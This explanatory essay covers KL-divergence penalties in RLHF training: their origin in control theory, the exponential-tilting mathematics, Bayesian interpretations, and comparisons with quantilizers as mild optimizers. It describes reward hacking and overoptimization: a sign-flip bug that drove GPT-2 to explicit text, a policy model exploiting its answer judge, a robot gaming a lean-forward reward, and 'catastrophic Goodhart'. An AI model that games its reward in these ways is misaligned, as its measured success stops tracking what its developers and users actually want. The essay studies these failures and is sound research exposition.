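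People who talked to the chatbots rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, for a maximum total of 35. The average total was 11.9 for the basic learner without the penalty and 14.7 for the best version with it. The penalized models drew more of the responses that the reward measured than the default model did, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to the rewards, which did not cover everything that makes a conversation good. Judging by the ratings, the penalty mainly kept reinforcement learning from making the default model worse.

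The 2019 paper uses the term "KL control" very broadly. It again cites Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik, but gives trust region policy optimization as a well-known example of the method. The term then covers both a limit on each update and a penalty on total departure from the default, although the two can give very different results, as in the coin example.

### Three purposes for one penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to a large pretrained language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one set of experiments the model continued a passage from a book, and people chose the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. A reward model learned from these choices. The language model then trained on the modified reward

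r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where x is the passage, y is the continuation and ρ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the continuations that π produces, the second term is β times the KL divergence. The paper says that it follows both of the earlier papers by Jaques.

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. One is to act as an entropy bonus, which keeps the model from settling on a few stock responses. Another is to keep the model within the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model had learned from the original model's writing, so its scores for very different text might be meaningless.

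The penalty's remaining purpose applied only to the style experiments, where it helped define the task. People judged the text's style, and the designers relied on closeness to the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" The default was partly an ideal here, as in Kárný's control problems, because the designers wanted the original model's fluency for its own sake.

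Besides using the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues tried to keep the reward model useful by collecting new human judgements throughout training, so that it was also trained on text the language model was currently producing. This improved results for summarizing articles but made little difference in the style experiments.

Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in the style experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for descriptive text. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.4 per token. Interpreted as evidence, a divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1 that a typical continuation came from the trained model and not the original.

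Ziegler and colleagues also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that acts as a trust region of sorts by discouraging large changes from the policy that produced the latest batch of text. PPO kept individual updates small, while the KL penalty discouraged the policy from drifting far from ρ over many updates. Without the KL penalty, the model ended up producing gibberish even though training still used PPO.

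A programming error showed that the KL penalty can keep text grammatical and coherent without keeping it decent. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model pursued the worst-rated text while staying close to natural language. Raters had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. None of the penalty's three stated purposes depends on the original model being safe.

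### From raw text to demonstrations

In OpenAI's next two papers, the default moved closer to what the designers wanted. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned their model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, penalizing divergence from the supervised version with β = 0.05. They wrote that the penalty was meant to encourage variety and to keep the summaries similar to those used to train the reward model. The penalty no longer had to supply part of the task, since people now judged the quality of the whole summary.

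*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to carry out users' requests. Its reference policy came from supervised training on about 13,000 prompts, for which hired workers had written good responses. The paper's only stated purpose for the KL penalty is to reduce overoptimization of the reward model, in which training pushes the measured reward so high that it stops tracking what people want.

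Penalizing departures from the model trained on demonstrations did not preserve everything GPT-3 could do. Reinforcement learning made the model worse on some public language tests, so the researchers mixed in training on the original pretraining text. This added term also penalizes deviation, but in the opposite direction. It raises the probability of text in the pretraining data, so it penalizes the model most for neglecting what the data contain, as in the objective for human-like driving. InstructGPT thus had two defaults, because the KL penalty discouraged it from going beyond the supervised model and the added term discouraged it from forgetting the pretraining text.

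By this stage the reference policy had little in common with passive dynamics. An uncontrolled rocket follows physical law, but InstructGPT's reference policy came from an earlier round of deliberate training. Zero divergence would have meant that reinforcement learning had not changed the policy, just as it means in Todorov's problems that the controller has not changed the dynamics. The model would also still have behaved much as the demonstrations had taught it to, which is closer to Kárný's idea of success.

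### What the citations establish

Similar equations do not show that one group borrowed from another. Rawlik and colleagues released their 2010 work after learning that Kappen and co-workers had independently developed a method that overlapped with it considerably. The link between KL control and language models is better documented, because each paper cites its immediate source.

| Paper | Fixed default | Source credited for the penalty |
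|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | Network trained on songs or molecules | Todorov; Kappen and co-workers; Rawlik and co-workers |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Model trained on conversations | The same three groups, and the 2017 paper |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Pretrained GPT-2 | Both papers by Jaques |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Model trained on Reddit summaries | The 2019 paper by Jaques |
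| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Model trained on demonstrations | Stiennon and co-workers |

The names from control theory do not appear after the second row. Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Stiennon and colleagues cite Todorov, Kappen or Rawlik. The summarization paper does cite *Sequence Tutor*, but as an example of reinforcement learning with an automatic score. The influence of control theory is therefore indirect. The OpenAI researchers adopted a penalty that had worked on melodies and chatbots, and explained it by the practical problems it solved for them. They did not present their models as controlled versions of a passive system.

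Later accounts sometimes shorten this history. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the objective to Kappen's 2005 paper and Todorov's first paper, and says that Ziegler and Korbak, with their co-authors, adopted it for language models. The origin is right, but this account omits Jaques, whose two papers Ziegler and colleagues credit, so a reader could easily conclude that the developers of language models went to control theory for a way to restrain them.

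Dymetman also gives a more exact reason for the penalty. In much recent training, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. Under that reward alone, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that can produce many. With a small KL penalty, the best policy is close to the original model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers in their original proportions. Dymetman argues that real training can miss this ideal policy. A network that cannot represent it may concentrate on a few correct answers as the penalty shrinks, losing the variety that the default was meant to preserve.

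## Is the penalty in language-model training the same mathematics?

The mathematics is the same for a model that only writes text. Dividing the training objective by a constant turns it into one of Todorov's control problems, with the same solution. The match is weaker when the model uses tools or talks to people, and the penalty has a different purpose even where the equations are the same.

### Matching the terms

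Given a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ),

where y is a response drawn from π, r is its reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the penalty strength. Dividing by β and changing the sign gives a cost to minimize:

E[ −r(x, y)/β ] + KL( π || π_ref ).

This is a state cost plus a KL cost with no coefficient, as in Todorov's problems.

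In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) work through the correspondence token by token. Each token determines the next state, so the model can set the probabilities of the next states directly, as Todorov allowed the controller to do.

| KL control | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Passive dynamics p | The reference policy's next-token probabilities |
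| Controlled probabilities u | The trained policy's next-token probabilities |
| State cost q | −r/β, usually charged only when the response ends |
| KL cost of each step | KL cost of each token, adding up to the divergence for the whole response |
| Desirability z | Average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations |

The last row depends on a result that Zhou and colleagues restate for text. If V(x) is the highest penalized reward obtainable from state x onwards, then exp(V(x)/β) equals the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of the response. Todorov's z was likewise an average over uncontrolled paths. A developer can therefore work out the best policy by having the reference policy finish many responses and recording the rewards. The Q♯ algorithm does roughly this. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged, trains a second model to predict the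 rewards of the reference policy's continuations, and uses the predictions to reweight each token. In one experiment, a second model with 1 billion parameters guided a language model with 70 billion.

### Three possible responses

For whole responses, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this by setting the slope of the objective to zero for every response at once. That makes log(π*/π_ref) equal to r/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. The operation is called exponential tilting, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* names the result the "reward-tilted reference".

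Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 5. The reference policy nearly always gives A, sometimes gives B, and gives C once in a thousand times.

| | Reward | Reference policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90.0% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 3.8% |
| B | 1 | 9.9% | 15.2% | 20.4% | 3.1% |
| C | 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11.3% | 93.1% |
| Average reward | | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 4.69 |
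| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 6.21 |

At β = 1, tilting multiplies the odds of C against A by e⁵, or about 148. Halving β squares that factor, to about 22,000. As β falls, C goes from an occasional answer to almost the only one over a narrow range, reaching about half of all responses at β = 0.7.

B's probability is double its original value at β = 1 but less than a third of it at β = 0.5, although its reward is the same. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which rises from 0.28 at β = 1 to 1.58 at β = 0.5. This threshold corresponds to the benchmark in Todorov's framework. At β = 1, C has a reward of 5 and a penalty of 4.72 for having become more likely, while A has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.28 for having become less likely. Reward minus penalty is 0.28 for all three responses.

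Always giving C would produce a divergence of 6.9 nats. At β = 1, the penalized reward would be −1.9, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged. At β = 0.5, it would be 1.55, slightly below the optimum of 1.58.

The token-by-token calculation gives the same answer. Suppose A begins with "Yes", while B and C both begin with "Perhaps". The reference policy starts with "Perhaps" one time in ten. After "Perhaps", it continues to C one time in a hundred. At β = 1, exp(r/β) averages 4.18 over the continuations of "Perhaps" and is 1 after "Yes". Tilting raises the probability of starting with "Perhaps" from 10 to 32 per cent, and the probability of then continuing to C from 1 to 36 per cent. Multiplying the two new probabilities gives C's 11 per cent.

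Taking the average before the exponential would give a different policy. Zhou and colleagues criticize two earlier methods for rating each token by the plain average reward that follows it under the reference policy. After "Perhaps", that average is 1.04, because the rare reward of 5 barely affects it. At β = 0.5, these methods would produce C only 46 per cent of the time.

Anyone who knows both policies can also use the tilting formula in reverse to recover differences in reward. At β = 1, log(π*/π_ref) is 4.72 for C and −0.28 for A, a difference of 5, which equals the difference in their rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF introduced in 2023, relies on this. Developers start with pairs of responses and people's choices between them, and train the policy so that its log-ratios predict the choices, without a separate reward model. Zhao explains that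 the unknown constant β log Z cancels because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

### The reference policy as a prior belief

Todorov had already matched the passive dynamics to a statistician's prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, do the same for language models, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior, or updated belief. The penalized objective equals

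β log Z − β KL( π || π* ),

so maximizing it means bringing π as close as possible to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. The divergence in this expression is from π*, while the one in the original penalty is from π_ref.

The Bayesian reading is exact when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that a text is inoffensive, and the reward is the log of that estimate. At β = 1, the best policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Before rescaling, a text with a 90 per cent chance of being inoffensive has its reference probability multiplied by 0.9, and a text with a 1 per cent chance has it multiplied by 0.01. Setting β = 0.5 squares these factors, as if two independent classifiers had made the same judgement.

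Reward models trained on human comparisons have a similar natural scale. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a person prefers one response to another are e raised to the difference in reward. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the reference policy's odds by the odds of human preference. At β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, it multiplies them by the twentieth power of the odds of human preference. If people prefer one summary by 3 to 1, that factor is about 3.5 billion. A Bayesian would need twenty independent judgements of that strength to justify such an update. The equations may therefore describe Bayesian inference, but the chosen β gives the evidence far too much weight.

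Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models. Without the divergence penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. They regard this collapse as a flaw in the objective, which would remain even if the reward were correct and the learner had explored every possible text. They also note that generative distributional control gets comparable results by fitting a target distribution, without maximizing reward. They therefore credit the divergence, rather than reward maximization, for the success of both approaches.

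Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, agreed with much of this in a discussion on the Alignment Forum, but wrote that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". He thought a model should usually give the answer that looks best, and saw no reason for that to be random. He thought a developer who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly, since web text is not an especially good guide to it. He was interested in the penalty for practical reasons: it keeps the model exploring and slows the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

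Later work supports the point about variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and finds that a KL penalty only counteracts the collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the example above, this policy would give B one time in six and C the rest of the time, without any reference policy.

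Korbak replied to Christiano that web text may be valuable in itself, because it contains human knowledge, rules of reasoning and values. If so, the reward model only has to judge text that resembles what people write, which is easier than judging every possible text. Korbak added that a Bayesian "shouldn't trust your reward model blindly". Another participant doubted that people could ever give reliable feedback on matters such as whether a model is telling the truth, and thought that staying close to existing text would protect against bad feedback.

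The mathematics cannot settle this disagreement, because C gets 11 per cent at β = 1 whatever the reason for its rarity. C may be rare because few people know the right answer, in which case the penalty suppresses a good response. Or it may be nonsense that the reward model happens to score too highly, in which case its rarity is evidence that the score is wrong. Treating the reference policy as a prior makes sense to the extent that how often people write something is evidence of how good it is. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

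### Tools, users and chance

Once a model can act on the world, its choice of token no longer always determines the next state. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that the next state remains certain if the model uses a tool that adds no randomness. A calculator adds none, but a live web search may, and a human user does.

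Control theorists had already encountered this problem with vehicles. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, point out that if the passive dynamics include the wind, Todorov's solution changes the wind's probabilities as well as the vehicle's. *Ordinary Differential Equation Methods For Markov Decision Processes* (2016) deals with this by dividing the state into a part the controller can set and a part set by nature.

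For a language model, the same mistake would look like overconfidence. Suppose that a model can answer from memory for a reward of 1 or run a search that earns 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β is 1. Searching earns 0.5 on average, so the best policy searches 38 per cent of the time. Under Todorov's linear equation, the search would have a value of 2.76 and the policy would choose it 85 per cent of the time, because the equation assumes that the controller can also raise the search's chance of success to 94 per cent. Korbak calls this an optimism bias.

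The correct equations, which Zhou and colleagues give before turning to plain text, use an ordinary average over what the environment might do and apply exponential tilting only to what the model chooses. Because the equations combine the two, the problem is no longer linear in z.

The penalty therefore applies to actions, although people mostly care about outcomes. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, an online discussion, makes this criticism. But the environment responds to a given action the same way whichever policy chose it, so the divergence between the two policies' outcomes cannot exceed the divergence between their actions. It can be much smaller, because a model that rewords every sentence may incur a penalty of many nats without changing anything important. The penalty also doesn't measure damage. If the reference policy issues a delete command one time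 in a hundred, making that command certain adds 4.6 nats, whether the folder contains temporary files or a company's only copy of its accounts.

### A price chosen by hand and a default made by training

In Todorov's hillside parking problem, the noise determined how to convert divergence into energy: one nat equaled σ², the variance of the noise, which an engineer could measure. No measurable quantity determines β in this way. Jaques and colleagues set it by ear, and Ziegler and colleagues tuned it to reach a target divergence.

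Dymetman objects that β "has no transparent meaning". Suppose a checker marks answers right or wrong, and a developer wants 90 per cent of them to be right. The required β is 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10 per cent of the time and just over 0.45 if it is right 50 per cent of the time. If the reference policy is already right 90 per cent of the time, β must be infinite, which leaves the policy unchanged. Two experiments with the same β can therefore have very different targets, and Dymetman suggests that developers specify the share of correct answers instead.

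Noise in a machine has a partial counterpart in the variability of text. Always choosing a particular token adds log 2, or 0.7 nats, to the KL divergence if the reference policy gives that token a 50 per cent chance, and 4.6 nats if it gives the token a 1 per cent chance. As in a noisy machine, the penalty for a change is smaller where the default is more variable. But the variation in text comes from the documents and demonstrations that developers chose for training, so different choices would have produced different penalties.

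A learned default also lacks physical limits like those in the corridor. Neural language models give every text a nonzero probability, although Zhao notes that a whole response can be astronomically unlikely. If the reference policy gives each of 100 tokens a one in a hundred chance, a policy that always writes that response has a divergence of 460 nats from the reference. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 23 units of reward, which a large enough error in the reward model would outweigh.

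### Training that misses the optimum

The tilting formula covers every possible response, but a training run learns only from the responses it samples. At the start, the policy in the three-response example produces C about once in a thousand samples. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first thousand samples won't include C, and until C is sampled, its reward of 5 has no effect on training.

Trainers also usually estimate the penalty from samples, by averaging log(π/π_ref) over the responses they have drawn. At the optimum for β = 1, this log ratio is −0.28 for A, 0.72 for B and 4.72 for C, and its true average is 0.49. Small samples often miss the rare responses that account for most of the divergence. A batch of ten responses has a 30 per cent chance of containing no C, and the average estimate for such batches is slightly below zero, though the true divergence is never negative.

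Zhou and colleagues tested several training methods on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. Pretraining teaches the model the shortcut of picking a path at random and following it to the end. With five paths, the model would be right a fifth of the time, and choosing correctly every time would require a divergence from this default of only log 5, or 1.6 nats. Yet REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, and the other methods that train the policy's weights directly did no better than random choice. Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy. The correct behaviour was close to the default, and the other methods failed because of how they searched for it.

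Dymetman gives an example of the warning about networks that cannot represent the ideal policy. The task was to produce strings of three symbols in which the first and last symbols matched, and the original model was right about 35 per cent of the time. The ideal policy would keep all nine correct strings in their original proportions, but the trained policy could not represent it because it saw only the previous symbol. At β = 0.2, the three strings that repeat a single symbol made up 97 per cent of its output, whereas under the ideal policy the other six correct strings would have made up nearly half. At β = 0.1, just one of the three repeating strings made up 97 per cent. A policy with enough memory to represent the ideal also collapsed when β was low enough, because training pushed so hard towards correctness early on.

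Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of a target distribution from the attempt to reach it. These results show why this is useful, since any guarantee derived from π* applies to the target, which a trained model may not reach.

### Paying for distrust

*Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) describes the control cost as the effort an action requires. In the hillside example, that effort was real because using the engine burned fuel. But a language model uses no more electricity to write an unusual sentence than an ordinary one of the same length. Developers subtract the KL penalty from the model's score during training and don't apply it afterward.

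Developers add the penalty mainly because they don't fully trust the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, introduces it as a remedy for overfitting to the reward function. Zhao repeats the concern of Ziegler and colleagues that scores for unfamiliar text may be unreliable. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not how wrong the reward model is. Developers use that distance as a rough guide to where the scores become unreliable, but the guide can be wrong because a reward model's scores may be inaccurate for common text and accurate for rare text.

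Using the penalty this way also assumes that the reference policy deserves more trust than the reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition, which describes the reference policy as "known (reliable)". The calculations that follow only require the reference policy to be known.

Because the two penalties have different purposes, designers should treat them differently as the reward improves. A car that must park on a hill still burns fuel even if its goal is specified perfectly, so its designers should keep penalizing fuel use. If developers completely trusted a language model's reward, including how it scores variety, they would have little reason to penalize the finished model for departing from its default.

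## How mild does a charge for deviation make an optimizer?

Developers who don't fully trust a reward may want mild optimization, in which a system pursues a goal without pushing its measure as high as possible. One way to build it is to penalize departures from a default behaviour. The default supplies a range of ordinary options, and the penalty limits how strongly the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes, can influence the choice among them. The mildness depends on the kind of limit. KL divergence is an average over everything the policy does, so a policy can stay within a modest KL limit and still make one rare outcome common.

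### Sampling from the best of the default

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a mild optimizer that uses a default but no penalty. It ranks the default's options by expected reward and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 0.1, it samples from the top tenth of what the default would do. If q is 1, it imitates the default, and as q approaches zero, it comes to choose the highest-scoring option in the default's support.

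MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an AI system asked to cure cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common, and a badly specified goal might score this plan highly. But people would hardly ever attempt it, so a quantilizer whose default is human behaviour is unlikely to pick it.

A quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No option can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the default. Expected harm is the sum of each option's probability times the harm it might do, so it is also at most 1/q times the default's, even if nobody knows what the harm is. The limit is ten times the default's expected harm when q = 0.1, and a hundred times when q = 0.01.

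Taylor also proved that no other rule scores higher within the same limit. If a rule makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the default, a harm that comes only from that option will break the limit. The best rule therefore raises the top-scoring options to 1/q times their default probability and drops the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that this guarantee requires a limit on how beneficial the effects left out of the reward can be, but not on how harmful they can be. Suppose the default takes action A half the time, with a hidden loss of 100, and action B the other half, with a hidden gain of 100. The hidden effects average zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might always choose A and lose 100 each time. Carey shows that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited,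 only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learner on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

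### A one-in-a-million harm

A KL budget is a hard limit on total divergence. To compare it with a quantilizer, suppose the default causes some harm one time in a million and each method is allowed 10 nats of divergence. A quantilizer reaches that divergence when q is 1 in 22,026, because every option it can choose is then 22,026 times as likely as under the default, and log(22,026) is 10. The probability that the quantilizer causes the harm is therefore at most 22,026 in a million, or 2.2 per cent.

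The worst case for the KL budget is a reward that singles the harm out. The policy then uses the whole budget to make the harm more likely and leaves everything else in its original proportions. If p is the harm's default probability and h its new one, the divergence is

h log(h/p) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − p)).

At h = 0.76, the first term is 0.76 × log(760,000), or 10.29. The second is 0.24 × log(0.24), or −0.34, so the total is 9.95 nats. The budget runs out at a probability just above 76 per cent.

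For a budget of 1 nat, the figure is about 9.5 per cent. The first term is 0.095 × log(95,000), or 1.09, and the second is 0.905 × log(0.905), or −0.09.

| Divergence allowed | Matching q | Most harm from a quantilizer | Most harm under a KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.37 | 0.0003% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 0.0067 | 0.015% | 41% |
| 10 nats | 0.000045 | 2.2% | 76% |

The gap arises because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. At a probability of 76 per cent, the harm is 760,000 times as likely as before, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 13.5 nats, and it counts toward the average only when the policy causes the harm. A quantilizer applies the same cap to the ratio for every option, so a low ratio for some options does not allow a higher one for others.

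Making the default safer also helps much less under a KL budget than with a quantilizer. Halving p, the default's probability of causing the harm, halves the maximum probability of harm under a quantilizer. With a KL budget of 10 nats, p would have to be about 1 in 10¹⁹⁹ to limit the probability of harm to 2.2 per cent.

The outcome is usually less extreme when ordinary options also score well. Suppose the harmful option gets the top score, but so do acceptable options that make up 1 per cent of the default's behaviour. A policy that picks only top-scoring options, in the default's proportions, has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the default and causes the harm only once in 10,000 times. The default's ordinary options therefore protect against a rare harm only if some of them get about as high a reward as the harmful option.

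Quantilizing this finely takes a lot of sampling. A simple approximation is to draw n responses from the default and keep the one with the highest score. The harmful response can be chosen only if it is among the n, so its probability rises by at most a factor of n. But matching the 22,026-fold limit would take 22,026 draws for every answer. GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build.

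### A price instead of a budget

Language-model developers more often set a price per nat, β, than a hard budget. Exponential tilting changes each response's probability by a factor of exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. An average can't be smaller than its smallest term, so Z is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. Every response therefore satisfies

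π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min) / β ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is e¹⁰, or 22,026 again. So a KL penalty with a bounded reward gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. But the limit grows exponentially as β falls, and at β = 0.05 it is 485 million, which gives no protection against a one-in-a-million harm.

If the reward has no upper bound, no value of β limits how strongly the policy can favor a rare response. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million response becomes as common as all the others together if it scores about 1.4 points more than they do. If it scores 2.8 points more, the policy almost always gives that response. Reward model scores commonly have no fixed maximum. A developer can clip them, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) warns that this can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with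 clipped rewards would have no reason to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

Even with a bounded reward, a quantilizer treats high scores differently from a KL-penalized optimizer. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a quantilizer whose reward readings are wrong in a few states. The agent first visits every state, then picks at random among those with a reading above a threshold. If corrupt states are a small enough share of the total, its long-run loss is close to zero. The paper shows that soft-max policies, which choose states with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward, have no comparable guarantee. A KL-penalized optimum with a uniform default is a soft-max policy.

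Suppose a hundred good states have a reading of 0.9 and one corrupt state has a reading of 1. A quantilizer that chooses at random among readings of 0.9 or more ignores the difference between them, so it picks the corrupt state one time in 101. A soft-max policy with β = 0.01 amplifies the difference. It makes the corrupt state 22,026 times as likely as any one of the good states, so it picks the corrupt state more than 99 per cent of the time.

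### When extreme scores are not rare enough

Kwa and colleagues study unbounded rewards by looking at how quickly high rewards become rare under the default. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. They prove that if the default's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the default is arbitrarily close to zero.

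The proof uses a high threshold t and a policy that raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because t × c/t = c. Suppose c is 10 and the default exceeds t with probability 1/t³.

| Threshold t | Raised probability | KL divergence if the default exceeds t with probability 1/t³ | KL divergence if that probability is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
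| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The policy gains at least 10 points of reward in every case. With the heavy tail, it can make the divergence arbitrarily small by aiming for rarer and larger scores. With the exponential tail, a score a thousand times higher is so much rarer that the divergence stays at about 10 nats.

The tilting formula also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. The average of exp(r/β) under the default is then infinite, however large the penalty weight β is, so Z is infinite and the penalized objective has no maximum.

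The result carries over to language models because each token fixes the next state and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed but true quality is not, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward at almost no divergence while being no better than the default. Quantilizers have a similar weakness under slightly stronger conditions, including that errors are independent of quality. As the score required for selection rises, the average quality of the selected outputs approaches the default's, although the quantilizer's limit on harm still holds.

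These proofs show that such policies exist, but a training run may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow in practice. They also prove a more hopeful result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. In that case, tilting by the exponential of quality plus error is the same as tilting each separately, so the policy's quality rises along with its error. If quality has no upper limit, it rises without limit as β falls, provided the averages involved remain finite.

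To find out which case applies, the team examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. The scores for the written texts roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. The team then searched for sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, with a divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model.

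The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so the models may have heavier tails than it found. Light tails are also not enough if errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which outputs of middling quality get noisy scores and all others get exact ones. Selecting for very high scores then mostly finds middling outputs that were scored too high by chance, because exceptionally good outputs are even rarer.

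### How far training can go before quality falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the same problem in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They chose one reward to represent what people really want, then trained language models on a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the default's typical output. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the default. Cohen and colleagues describe the relationship between this divergence and the real reward as roughly quadratic with a negative leading coefficient, so the real reward rises at first, peaks and then falls. On such a curve, a model twice as far from the default as the peak has the same real reward as the default.

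A KL budget helps here if it stops training near the peak, but developers can't locate the peak without measuring the real reward. Kwa and colleagues found that the open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, so they suggest that the curves turn down because errors depend on quality. In that case, whatever makes a response score too highly may also make it worse.

Recent experiments show similar falls with other kinds of reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model judging its answers. The judge could see the correct answers, but the smaller model still learned to exploit it, and the true reward collapsed.

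Ackermann and colleagues connect such failures with narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer greatly changes its score. For instance, a judge might score a wrong answer highly because of its formatting. They penalized steep gradients during training, which steers the model towards broader peaks. This worked better than a KL penalty on tasks scored by reward models, fixed rules and model judges. The method restrains the optimizer without measuring its distance from a default. It may not catch errors that are spread evenly over many similar answers. The supporting theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens.

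In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the KL penalty selectively. They trained image generators with a reward for legible text in pictures. Without a penalty, the generators produced readable text in noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds. The team also ranked the images under two other reward models, and treated an image as suspicious if its rank under the training reward was unusually high by comparison. Penalizing only the most suspicious images, about 10 per cent of each batch, was enough to prevent reward hacking.

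This result suggests that an ordinary KL penalty mostly penalizes changes that don't need restraint. But the selective method works only if the other reward models don't have the same errors as the training reward.

### Small steps and long episodes

So far, we have treated everything the policy does as a single choice. Real systems make many choices in a row, and their divergences add up. A model that averages 0.04 nats per token has a total divergence of 10 nats after 250 tokens and 400 nats after 10,000. With 400 nats, the model could make almost any very rare outcome nearly certain.

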